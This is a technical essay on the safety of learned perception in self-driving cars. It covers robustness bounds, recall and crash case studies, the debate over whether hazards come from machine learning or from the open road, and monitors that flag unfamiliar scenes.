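If engineers keep a conventional controller and use a network only to measure the car's position, they can sometimes still prove guarantees about how the car will behave. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2020) studies a car whose network estimates its position from camera images, and assumes that the car's response to commands is linear and known. The difficulty is that the network is accurate only near positions that its training data cover, and the car stays near those positions only if the network is accurate.

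A simplified example shows how to break the circle. Let $x$ be the car's distance from the lane centre. Suppose engineers can prove that the controller keeps $x$ below 1.5 times the largest measurement error, plus 0.1 m for wind. Suppose also that the measurement error is at most 0.1 m at the centre and grows by at most $s$ metres for every metre the car moves away from it. If the car starts at the centre, its largest offset $x_{\max}$ satisfies

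$$x_{\max} \le 1.5\,(0.1 + s\,x_{\max}) + 0.1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x_{\max} \le \frac{0.25}{1 - 1.5\,s}$$

as long as $1.5\,s$ is less than 1. With $s = 0.2$, the car stays within 0.36 m of the centre. If the engineers have established the error bound for positions up to 0.5 m on either side, the proof is complete, because the car never leaves the region where the bound holds. With $s = 0.6$, the result is 2.5 m, which is outside that region and probably outside the lane, so it guarantees nothing. From $s = 0.67$ upwards there is no bound at all.

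More training data near the intended path can reduce the measurement error, and a gentler controller may amplify it less, though it usually also corrects for wind more slowly. To establish the error bound, engineers need closely spaced data and a limit on how quickly the error changes between data points. For example, if they test the network every 10 cm, find errors of at most 0.05 m and know that the error changes by no more than 0.4 m per metre, the error halfway between two test positions is at most 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.07 m.

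The image must also depend on the car's position in a predictable way. That is plausible for lane markings on a familiar road in steady light. On an open road, the same position can produce very different images at night, in snow or behind a bus, and the engineers would need data for all of them. Pedestrian detection fits these conditions even less well. A small change in the image can make the pedestrian's bounding box disappear, and because the output jumps from detected to undetected, its slope cannot be bounded.

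## Which of these hazards have been seen on public roads?

Engineers can rarely prove how a car with learned perception will behave on an open road, so much of the evidence about its hazards comes from what has gone wrong in traffic. The most useful public accounts are investigation reports and recall filings. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles has to write a "Part 573" report and send it to NHTSA, which publishes it. The form has a field for the cause of the defect, and Waymo, which runs the country's largest fleet of driverless taxis, left it blank in three reports between December 2025 and July 2026. Waymo sometimes explains what went wrong elsewhere in the reports, but it doesn't specify in any of them whether the fault lay in a neural network or in code that engineers wrote.

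Most of the cases below involve Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet. A recall in 2024 covered its entire fleet of 672 vehicles, and one in November 2026 covered 4,488. A fleet of that size encounters many more unusual situations than a small one, so the number of Waymo cases is not evidence that its cars are worse than others. Waymo owns the cars, so it usually handles a recall by updating their software or restricting where they may drive.

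### A wrong picture of the scene

On March 23, 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi ran into the back of a city bus in San Francisco at about 10 mph. The bus was articulated, with two sections joined by a flexible coupling, and as it pulled out ahead of the car, its rear section hid the front one. Cruise said its software had detected the front section earlier and kept predicting the bus's movement from that section's predicted path. The rear section was in plain view and slowing down, but the software gave priority to the prediction, and the car braked too late. Nobody was injured. Cruise changed the software within days and recalled 300 vehicles.

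Waymo's first recall followed a similar mistake. According to Engadget's *Waymo issues recall after one its self-driving taxis crashed into a pole*, two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck while another vehicle was towing it. A towed vehicle can point in one direction while traveling in another, and Waymo found that a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the vehicle towing it led its software to mispredict how the pickup would move.

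In both cases the cars detected the other vehicle, but the software mispredicted how it would move. Uber's software made a similar mistake in Tempe when it predicted a woman's path from her changing classification and discarded her measured movement. Cruise and Waymo each explained the faulty prediction but didn't disclose whether it came from a trained network or from rules written by an engineer.

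In Cruise's second case, on October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, struck her and stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) and injuring her severely. Cruise told NHTSA that the car's collision-detection software had wrongly registered a side impact. The car was supposed to leave the traffic lane after a side impact but stay where it was after a frontal one. Exponent, an engineering firm that analysed the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that one of the car's cameras showed the woman's legs while she was under the car. The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them.

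The software misclassified the crash as a side impact and pulled over, a sensible response to a side impact that hurt someone in this case. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. California suspended the company's licence, and Cruise soon paused all its driverless taxis. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.

Sometimes camera images are poor before any software processes them. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) relies on cameras without lidar. It is a driver-assistance system, so a person has to watch the road and take over when necessary. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into four crashes in which a Tesla using the system had entered an area of reduced visibility, from conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The investigation initially covered about 2.4 million cars. In March 2026 NHTSA extended it to about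 3.2 million and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the stage before it can seek a recall. The agency is concerned that the software may not detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras, or may warn the driver too late.

NHTSA's opening of these investigations does not establish that the system caused the crashes. Glare can completely remove a pedestrian from the image, and no amount of training would let a network find her there. The car could still slow down or alert the driver if it detected that the image had become useless. The remedy depends heavily on which of these steps failed in each crash.

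### An order from an officer out of sight

On May 8, 2026, police officers were directing traffic by hand at an intersection when one signalled a Waymo car to stop. The car stopped, but cross traffic then briefly hid the officer from its sensors. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. AutoSpies, a car-enthusiast site, gives this account in *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a summary of the recall filing. Waymo gives a shorter but consistent account in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, saying the car followed the officer's directions until something temporarily obstructed the officer.

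A human driver knows that an officer's order to stop still applies when a lorry passes between them. Software has to keep the order in memory and needs a criterion for when it ends, such as a new signal or the officer's departure. The public accounts don't show whether the software dropped the order once the officer disappeared from view, or kept it but treated the clear intersection as permission to go. Either would be a functional insufficiency in the sense of ISO 21448, with the passing traffic as the triggering condition.

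The car also couldn't detect the vehicle behind the obstruction. An officer often stands in an intersection because drivers can't see everything there. Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on November 6. It filed the recall, which covered 4,488 vehicles, on November 19.

### Hazards that the car detected and then misjudged

On April 20, 2026, during extreme weather in San Antonio, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove into it, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). No one was injured, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because on faster roads they might slow down for such water but not stop.

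This filing is more informative than most because it rules out a failure to detect the water. The error came later, in judging how dangerous the water was or in choosing what to do. Many planners make such choices by adding up penalties. Suppose a planner assigns 1,000 points to driving into deep water and 30 points to stopping on a fast road, where another car might hit it from behind. If the estimated probability of deep water is 2%, driving on carries an average penalty of 20 points, so the car continues. At 4% the penalty is 40 points, and the car stops. A car with faultless sensors can therefore enter a flood because its probability estimate is slightly too low or because somebody set the penalty for stopping too high. The filing gives no such figures, but it does limit the problem to higher-speed roads, where stopping is riskier.

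Waymo had made an error of this kind before. On May 21, 2024, one of its cars was pulling over in an alley to pick up a passenger when it hit a telephone pole at 8 mph. The poles stood at street level, with no kerb. Engadget reports that the software had assigned the pole a low damage score and had not accounted for the hard edge of the alley. It is unclear from this explanation whether an engineer chose the score or a network learned it.

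Waymo fixed the pole problem in software. Its first response to the flood was to restrict where and when its cars may drive. From the day of the incident, it used weather-based controls and map changes to keep cars off faster roads when the risk of flooding was elevated. These restrictions reduce the danger but don't improve the car's ability to judge water, and they depend on someone predicting where the water will be. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report in May.

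### Closed lanes and other temporary rules

Roadworks can close a lane overnight, with only some cones and a sign to mark the change. Waymo's cars had repeated trouble with this in 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the spring incidents and the first remedy, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the numbers for the autumn.

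| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 | One car drives past ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone in Phoenix |
| April 19 | Five more cars do so in Phoenix; Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has taken measures |
| May 18 | Seven cars drive between cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area; Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| June 8 | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
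| June 16 to 29 | Waymo updates the software; freeway driving begins to resume on June 25 |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight closed-lane incidents |
| November 9 | Three closed-lane incidents |
| November 19 | Waymo recalls 4,488 vehicles |

A passenger in one of the May incidents told CBS News that the car sped up among the construction signs while police pursued it (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents. Construction workers, who expect the cones to keep traffic out, were probably most at risk.

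Waymo named two faults in the recall report it submitted on July 2. The cars could fail to recognise a construction zone, or they could give too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. According to the filing, the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the closure signs. For the Bay Area, Waymo joined the two explanations with "and/or", so it's impossible to tell how many of the seven cars detected the closure and entered anyway. The remedy improved recognition, gave construction zones more weight, and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to send fewer cars towards planned roadworks.

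Of the 24 incidents in the table, 16 happened on four days, which suggests a further problem. All the cars in a fleet run much the same software, so if one misreads a row of cones, the next one to arrive is likely to misread it too. A confusing layout would confuse only some human drivers. The 24 incidents are therefore weaker evidence about how many kinds of roadworks confuse the cars than 24 incidents at different sites would be. But they also show how quickly a single bad layout can cause several dangerous events.

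The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, the department cited three cars that had entered construction zones in Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and one that had tried to get around a police car during a traffic break. In a traffic break, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, a patrol car switches on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. Hogan, a car journalist, was confused by his first one, but he slowed down and stayed behind. The Waymo car briefly used the shoulder to try to pass. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways throughout the United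 States while it worked on a remedy.

The autumn incidents show that the June software changes covered too few of the ways a lane can be closed. The software may still have done what it was meant to do, since Waymo attributes the incidents to unusual circumstances and the closures may have differed from those in Phoenix and the Bay Area.

Three people died in a crash at a temporary closure on an expressway in China's Anhui province on the night of March 29, 2025. A Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 km/h with driver assistance active. Roadworks had closed part of the road and diverted traffic into the opposite carriageway. By Xiaomi's account, the system detected an obstacle, warned the driver and began to slow the car. The driver took over about a second later, and within a few seconds of the warning the car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h.

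At 116 km/h a car covers about 64 m in two seconds. Braking to a stop at 8 m/s² takes about 65 m, even if the driver reacts instantly. A warning two seconds before a barrier therefore leaves an attentive driver almost no chance of stopping, though steering may still help. In September 2025 Xiaomi recalled 116,887 SU7s. China's market regulator said the cars' highway assistance might not adequately recognise, warn of or handle some extreme situations. The notice describes a weakness like the one seen in the crash but does not establish the crash's cause. Xiaomi's timeline comes from the company's own data.

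### School buses and whether a fix holds

American law generally requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a small stop sign that swings out from the side. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station aired video of a Waymo car driving around such a bus. According to NHTSA's letter to Waymo, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the car came out of a side street to the right of the bus, passed close to children who were getting off, and turned left across the front of the bus. NHTSA opened an investigation that October.

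Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) why some of its cars stopped for school buses and then drove on while the stop arm was still out. The cars have a feature that keeps them from obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The feature had existed for some time without causing this problem. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do, and the release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. With the new method, the software sometimes classified a car stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on to get out of the way.

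Each part is reasonable on its own, since a car should not block a bus and better predictions should make driving safer. The danger arose when the new predictions reached an old feature that nobody had adjusted for them. A test of the prediction method alone could have shown an improvement, because the harm depended on how another part of the software used its output. Modern prediction methods are usually learned, so a learned component may well have started the problem, but Waymo's report does not specify whether this method was learned.

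Waymo recorded the first known event on September 22 and found the cause in October. Between November 5 and 17, it updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that they would no longer prioritise getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. The report mentions other improvements around school buses, but the main change it describes is to this priority, not to the predictions that had triggered the behaviour. Waymo decided on a formal recall on December 2, about two weeks after finishing the updates. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

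Incidents continued. The counts come from several organisations, which were not counting the same thing.

| Who counted | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Citations linked to the recalled behaviour, September 25 to November 14, 2025 | 12 |
| Austin school district | Passings of its buses, by early December 2025 | 19 |
| Austin school district | Passings of its buses, by late January 2026 | 23 |
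| Atlanta schools | Passings of their buses, May 2025 to January 2026 | 9 |
| NHTSA | All incidents found in its first investigation | Confidential |

The Austin district said that five of its first 19 cases happened after Waymo had assured it that new software would solve the problem (The Robot Report). In one of the 19, a student was still in the road. The later figures for both cities come from Blad (2026), *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. The Atlanta count starts in May 2025, three months before the release that Waymo blamed. Any of those passings that happened before the release must have had another cause.

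The NTSB investigated one incident that happened after the fix and gives the preliminary facts in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of January 12, 2026, a bus in Austin stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. A Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, a service in which a person advises the car from a distance. An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car then drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did, and there were no crashes.

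This failure differs from the one in the recall because the car stopped and sent a question to a person, who gave the wrong answer. An update that changes how the car ranks its priorities can't prevent such an error. NHTSA had asked about this possibility on December 3, when it requested the criteria the car or a remote agent uses to decide that the car may pass a stopped bus.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a recall query, which examines whether a remedy was adequate and covers 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) summarises the agency's opening document, in which NHTSA reported "a large number of reported incidents", most of them from after November 17, 2025, when Waymo finished the update. Opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed. Waymo told Reuters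 that it had improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

How bad "a majority" is depends on the period that the records cover. The recalled software was in wide use for about nine weeks, from mid-September to mid-November. Suppose the records run until the query opened, which leaves about 35 school weeks after the fix. If the weekly rate had not changed at all, about 80% of the incidents would fall after the fix, since

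$$\frac{35}{9 + 35} \approx 0.80.$$

Even if the fix had cut the rate by 70%, slightly more than half of the incidents would still have come after it. But if the records end in late January, when Waymo's answers to NHTSA were due, they cover only about six school weeks after the fix, and a majority in that period would mean that the rate had gone up. Growth in the fleet and closer attention from school districts could also have raised the count. So the statement is consistent with a fix that removed most of the problem or none of it.

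The recall concerned cars that slowed or stopped for a bus and then set off too early. NHTSA's first investigation was broader and asked about every passing of a bus with its stop arm out, including cases in which a car never stopped. Some of the later incidents may therefore involve faults that the update was never meant to correct, and the query is supposed to establish their causes. The danger to children is the same either way, but engineers need to know whether the old fault has come back or the update left others in place.

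### A crash with no obvious fault

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a girl near her elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had gotten out of the last of five cars queuing at an intersection and crossed quickly between it and the car ahead, according to preliminary NTSB findings reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance to take her to the hospital. Waymo says the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her.

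If that is right, perception and braking may both have worked as designed. The remaining question is whether 17 mph was a suitable speed beside a queue of parents' cars at the start of the school day. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the distance that slowed the car from 17 to 6 mph would have stopped a car travelling at

$$\sqrt{17^2 - 6^2} \approx 16 \text{ mph}.$$

A car going 1 mph slower and braking equally hard from the same point would have just about stopped in time. NHTSA is examining how the cars are meant to behave around schools at drop-off and pick-up times. Any fault it finds in that intended behavior would be in the specification, so a better detector would not have fixed it.

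### What a list of incidents can show

These cases prove that each type of hazard exists on real roads. They don't show how common each hazard is, because an incident enters the record only if somebody notices, documents and reports it. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film every vehicle passing an extended stop arm, while few intersections have a camera that would show a car ignoring a police officer's hand signal. School bus incidents may therefore dominate the record partly because they are more likely to be filmed.

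Outsiders also miss incidents that the company can see. Waymo found its first school-bus event through its own monitoring, and no citation followed. When NHTSA began its investigation, it had a media report of only one case. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the agency still considered other cases very likely because the fleet was driving 2 million miles a week.

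Calculating how often Waymo cars illegally pass stopped school buses requires a complete count of the violations and the number of stopped buses the cars have met. NHTSA asked Waymo for the second number, but in public the company has only spoken of "thousands" of school-bus encounters a week. If that means 2,000, the cars had about 14,000 encounters in the seven weeks in which they collected the 12 citations, or about one citation per 1,200 encounters. If it means 8,000, they received about one per 4,700. The true rate of illegal passing was probably higher than the citation rate, because many passings lead to no citation and many of the encounters may have been with moving buses.

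The record also does not support a comparison with human drivers. Human drivers passed the Austin bus five times in the same few minutes, and no federal investigation followed. Crash rates can support such a comparison because insurers and police record human crashes too.

After its car dragged the pedestrian, Cruise told NHTSA that, with the old software, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Few human drivers cover a million miles in a lifetime. A fleet that drives 2 million miles a week would encounter a hazard that frequent every 5 to 50 weeks.

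## Is the cause the learning or the open environment?

Waymo's recall reports do not state whether a neural network or hand-written code was at fault, so these incidents cannot show how much of the danger comes from learning and how much from the open road. Safety engineers base their arguments about this mainly on how they develop and test software.

### The chain from requirements to tests

Carmakers organise development as a V. Going down the left side, engineers turn requirements for the whole car into a design, then modules, then code. Going up the right side, they test each result against the document at the same level.

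Philip Koopman has argued for a decade that machine learning breaks this chain. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (2016), Koopman and Wagner point out that an autonomous car's requirements and high-level design are implicit in its training data, so testers have no written requirement for the learned parts. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2024), a talk at a US Department of Transportation workshop, Koopman showed a slide that reads "Machine Learning breaks the Vee" and listed "fundamental incompatibilities" between conventional safety engineering and machine learning.

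The loss matters because tests are weak evidence by themselves. Suppose careful development makes engineers 90% sure that a design is safe, and a test campaign passes every safe design but also half of the dangerous ones. After a pass, they can be

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5} \approx 95\%$$

sure. If they know nothing about how the design came about and start at 50%, the same pass takes them only to 67%. To reach 95% from there, the tests would have to catch about 95% of dangerous designs instead of half. Koopman still holds this view of testing. In June 2026 he called it a "big misunderstanding" that testing makes a product safe, as James reported in *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety* (2026).

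But Koopman also blames factors other than learning. The abstract of the 2016 paper names five challenges, one of which is inductive learning. Another, complex requirements, would remain even if engineers wrote all the software themselves. Koopman and Widen say that safety concerns are wider in scope for driverless cars especially because the cars operate in the open world. In *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, Koopman (2025) asks what happens to a safety case, which by definition covers a given environment, if nobody can know the whole environment.

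### The reply from Nolte and colleagues

*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) is a position paper, without experiments, that responds directly to Koopman's slide. Its authors come from a German university, a railway operator, a chipmaker and two vehicle manufacturers. They accept that learned components have their own risks, but argue that much of the difficulty comes from the open context and affects any automated driving system.

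To separate the effects of learning from those of the open environment, Nolte and colleagues first need to define AI. They reject the definition in the EU's AI Act because it could cover any sufficiently complex set of rules. Instead, they adopt the one in ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles. It defines an AI model as a construct of logical or arithmetical operations that generates an inference or prediction from input data "without being completely defined by human knowledge". All machine-learned models meet this definition. Nolte and colleagues say that older expert systems that draw conclusions from a store of facts also meet it, but software that only follows predefined rules does not.

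The boundary between a learned model and a control law is not completely sharp. Stability control predicts yaw rate from an equation that engineers wrote, but some of the numbers in it, such as tyre stiffness, come from measurements. Most people would still call the equation a control law because a person chose it and can explain each number.

Nolte and colleagues then use a scheme from Burton and Herd's *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*. The scheme locates uncertainty in the environment, in the system's observations of it, and in the system itself. Burton and Herd match each of these with a counterpart for a learned component, and Nolte and colleagues judge which counterparts are specific to learning.

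| Where the uncertainty lies | In any driving system | In a learned component | Specific to learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Unpredictable traffic, incomplete knowledge of the world | The range of possible inputs and the difficulty of the task | No |
| Observations | Sensor noise, limited range and field of view | Gaps in the data, wrong labels, uneven classes | Yes |
| System | Many interacting parts, decisions based on incomplete information | Opaque weights, large reactions to small changes in the input | Yes |

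The scheme helps sort causes, but it cannot measure how much each contributes. Causes in different rows also affect one another. A training set often has a gap because nobody knew the environment contained the missing object, so an engineer could put the same failure in the top or middle row.

Nolte and colleagues apply their argument to a hypothetical car that approaches a row of parked vehicles as a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The car behaves hazardously if it stays in the lane at a speed that leaves too little room to brake. The specification did not cover hidden areas that might contain people, and a pedestrian in such an area is the triggering condition. This analysis is the same whether the car uses a neural network or a formula. Learning becomes relevant only at the next step, which turns the missing concept into a requirement that the training data contain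 labelled hidden areas.

They chose a case in which the specification is at fault, so it could hardly have pointed to anything else. What happens after the repair is more revealing. If a hidden area begins 10 m ahead, the braking rule from the earlier example, with its deceleration of 5 m/s² and delay of 0.3 s but no range error, allows a speed $v$ that satisfies

$$\frac{v^2}{2 \times 5} + 0.3\,v = 10, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v \approx 8.6 \text{ m/s (31 km/h)}.$$

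A written rule applies this limit to every hidden area the car registers. A planner trained on labelled hidden areas will probably slow down near vans like those in its data, but engineers have to test whether it also slows down beside a skip or a hedge. Koopman's objection applies to this remaining problem.

### Four combinations

Burton and Herd consider a learned component acceptably safe if it fails rarely enough when each input is weighted by how often it occurs in use. In simplified form, the overall failure rate is

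$$\lambda = p_1 f_1 + p_2 f_2 + p_3 f_3 + \dots,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of driving that consists of situation $i$ and $f_i$ is how often the system behaves dangerously in it. Suppose a car fails in 10% of roadworks and 0.1% of everything else. If roadworks make up 1% of its driving, the total is about 0.2%. If they make up 5%, it is about 0.6%, with no change to the car. This calculation is the same for a network and for a formula.

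The environment determines $p$, while $f$ depends on both the system and the situation. An open road makes $p$ hard to know because it includes situations that nobody has listed. Learning makes $f$ hard to know because engineers cannot derive a network's behaviour and have to measure it instead.

| | Closed environment | Open environment |
|---|---|---|
| Control law | Engineers can list the situations and work out the behaviour in each | They can work out the behaviour, but only in situations they think of |
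| Learned model | They can list the situations and test the model in each | They can neither list all the situations nor work out the behaviour |

*A control law in a closed environment.* In June 2009 a Washington Metro train under automatic control ran into a stopped train, and nine people died. The NTSB found that a faulty track circuit had failed to detect the stopped train, so the control system treated the track as clear. The closed environment had allowed engineers to identify this kind of fault and devise a test for it after a near-collision in 2005, but the metro did not make sure that its staff used the test.

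An open environment causes problems even for a written control law. Radar measures how fast an object approaches, and a stopped lorry, a bridge and a manhole cover all approach at the car's speed. Height would distinguish them, but a sign 5 m above the road appears less than 3° above the horizontal at 100 m, and many car radars measure height poorly. Rueß and Burton mention manhole covers as a source of spurious radar reflections. A written rule therefore has to ignore some stationary obstacles or brake for some harmless objects.

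Carmakers' systems have made both errors. Volvo's manual for Pilot Assist, a driver-assistance system, warned that if the car ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary vehicle, the system would ignore that vehicle and accelerate to the set speed. In 2019 NHTSA began investigating about 550,000 Nissan Rogues with radar-based emergency braking after owners reported hard braking with nothing in the way. Nissan had linked some cases to places such as railway crossings and low bridges. The radar dilemma would exist without any learned model, which supports Nolte and colleagues. But Volvo was able to describe its system's error precisely in the manual.

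Koopman and Widen list two other incidents that can also be explained without a learned error. In one, a driving system rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph because its developers had programmed it to. In the other, a concert overloaded the mobile phone network, and robotaxis then became stranded on a street that was not part of the event.

*A learned model in a closed environment.* Burton and Herd describe a simple learned function for which Burton and other colleagues had built a convincing safety case in 2021. Its environment was closed in the sense that the developers could determine the relevant properties with high certainty, although no fence surrounded it. The function used a type of learning vector quantization, which in its basic form stores typical examples of each class and assigns a new input to the class of the nearest one. This allows some simple guarantees that are not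 available for a network that processes camera images. For example, if an input is 2 units from the nearest example of its class and 6 units from the nearest example of any other, no change to the input smaller than $(6-2)/2 = 2$ units can alter the result.

Learned models also fail in controlled surroundings. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US on science, describes a robot whose success at grasping objects drops sharply when the scene or the shape of its gripper changes. In a factory, the owner decides when to fit a new gripper and can retrain the model before restarting the line.

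The perception system that had trouble with people in bright yellow clothing is an example of a learned model in an open environment, because its developers did not control what people wore. Waymo's closed-lane incidents may be another example, but only if a learned component was at fault.

### Hazards that need both

A confident error on something new depends on both the learning and the open environment. In a fenced port, an unfamiliar vehicle has broken the site's rules, and the operator can stop all traffic while someone identifies it. On a road, unfamiliar objects are normal. A radar rule can also be wrong about an unfamiliar object, but engineers who know how the object moves and reflects radar can work out what the rule will do. They don't know what a network will output until they test it, and the network may be wrong with high confidence.

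The National Academies explain why the network may fail to detect something new. It learns only the features that its training task requires. For example, a network that tells trucks from cars by size and outline may have no feature for what a truck is carrying. A truck shedding its load would then produce much the same internal features as any other truck. Training on more varied data reduces this problem, but the data may still not vary in every way that will matter on the road.

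Training data can also have gaps in a closed environment, but engineers can find them. If a port has 20 types of vehicle and five kinds of lighting, they can check whether the data cover all 100 combinations. They can't do this for an open road. Written rules for an open road have gaps too, but these can be easier to spot. Anyone who reads "brake for stationary obstacles" can see that it leaves out moving ones, while it is much harder to see which objects are missing from a million images.

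On open roads, a repair can fail on a variant of the same situation whether the software is learned or written by hand, but learning makes such failures harder to predict. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again after the June update, and that could have happened with either kind of software. If an engineer writes a rule for cones, the next closure may use barrels, but the engineer can state which closures the rule covers. After retraining a network on pictures of cones, the team has to test whether it now recognises barrels, or even cones in another arrangement.

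### What it would cost to remove the learning

The four examples are not a fair test of whether learning is the cause, because the learned models have harder tasks. Measuring wheel speed, for example, doesn't require a neural network. Rueß and Burton point out that machine learning is often used because the inputs are complex, incomplete and noisy. If learned perception makes more errors than a brake controller, some of the difference comes from the task rather than from the learning.

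It is fairer to compare the two methods on the same images. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, programs had five guesses to name the main object in a photograph. A neural network by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton missed the right answer in 15.3% of cases, while the runner-up, which used features designed by people, missed it in 26.2%. The National Academies attribute unprecedented performance in perceiving the physical world to automatically learned features.

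The Caltech benchmark is closer to driving because it uses video from a car. It scores detectors by the share of pedestrians they miss at a low rate of false alarms. The results here are for pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and mostly in view.

| Detector | Pedestrians missed |
|---|---|
| HOG (2005), with hand-designed features based on the direction of edges | 68% |
| Checkerboards (2015), among the best with hand-designed features | about 18% |
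| RPN+BF (2016), with features learned by a neural network | 9.6% |

HOG was trained on different photographs, so its 68% overstates the disadvantage of designed features. Checkerboards is the better comparison, and it missed roughly twice as many people as the detector with learned features. Even this understates the effect of removing learning altogether, because both older detectors used example data to learn how to combine their features. All three detectors are AI models under the ISO/PAS 8800 definition. A detector written entirely by hand would almost certainly do worse than any of them, though no comparable figure exists.

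Doing without learned perception is less of a drawback where geometry is enough. A lidar can detect a solid object in the road without any learned idea of what it is. But geometry is not enough to recognise that a person at the kerb is a police officer, or that a bus is letting children off. A car without learned perception would make errors that are easier to analyse, but it would either miss more of what matters or have to drive somewhere much simpler.

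### Choosing the remedy

The failure rate depends on both the situations a vehicle encounters and how the network behaves in them, so no general percentage can say how much of it is due to the road and how much to the network. For a particular failure, though, engineers can often find out which of the two to change.

If the car missed people in yellow clothing, an obvious remedy is to train it on more images of them. If the specification never mentioned hidden pedestrians, engineers have to decide how slowly the car should pass parked vans before anyone can label the right behaviour. Collecting more data first would only show them that drivers make that decision differently. When a situation has too many variants for either remedy to work soon, developers can keep the car out of it, as Waymo did when it stopped driving on freeways.

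Engineers can test the diagnosis by replaying an incident in simulation with every object correctly identified. If the car still drives into the closed lane, it has a planning or specification problem that a better detector alone will not solve. A wrong diagnosis could lead engineers to fix the wrong component. In Waymo's flooded road incident, the car had already detected the water, so training the detector on thousands of flood pictures might not have changed its decision to drive on.

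Nolte and colleagues recommend starting with the behaviour of the whole car, before asking whether a broken part, a sensor limit, a network or the specification caused it. One analysis can then cover all these causes, but engineers still have to derive the network's performance requirements from it, and ISO/PAS 8800 gives no specific method for doing so. Nolte and colleagues call for more research on this link between the car's behaviour and the network's requirements, which Koopman says machine learning broke.

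## Can the vehicle notice and contain its own errors?

Engineers cannot test a learned model in every situation that can occur on an open road, so some of its errors will first appear in traffic. An error does less harm if the car detects in time that its perception may be wrong, or if a simpler part of the car stops it from acting on the error.

### Signs of an unfamiliar scene

A car can run several networks as an ensemble and raise an alarm when they disagree, although they may share the same gaps. Five networks also need about five times as much computing as one.

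Another method measures how far a scene is from the training data. A network converts each image or lidar scan into features, lists of numbers that its later layers use. Engineers store the features of the training examples. As the car drives, the software computes the features of each new image or scan, finds the 50 most similar stored ones and averages their distances from the new one. If the average exceeds a threshold, the car treats the scene as unfamiliar. The method can detect only differences that appear in the features, so it might miss a truck that is shedding its load.

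Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tested this method on nuScenes, a public collection of 20-second drives. The monitor was meant to flag every lidar scan in which a standard detector had missed a road user in a corridor reaching 50 m ahead, which happened in about 15% of scans. When set to catch 95% of these, it also flagged 87.4% of the scans in which the detector had missed nothing. The detector's own confidence predicted misses worse than chance, probably because crowded scenes contain more objects to miss and also more that are easy to detect.

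Yatbaz and colleagues then trained a small network on statistics of the detector's features. At the same setting, its false-alarm rate was 81.8% with a single scan and 75.9% with four successive scans. They present the monitor as an extra signal that takes little computation, not as a standalone safety mechanism.

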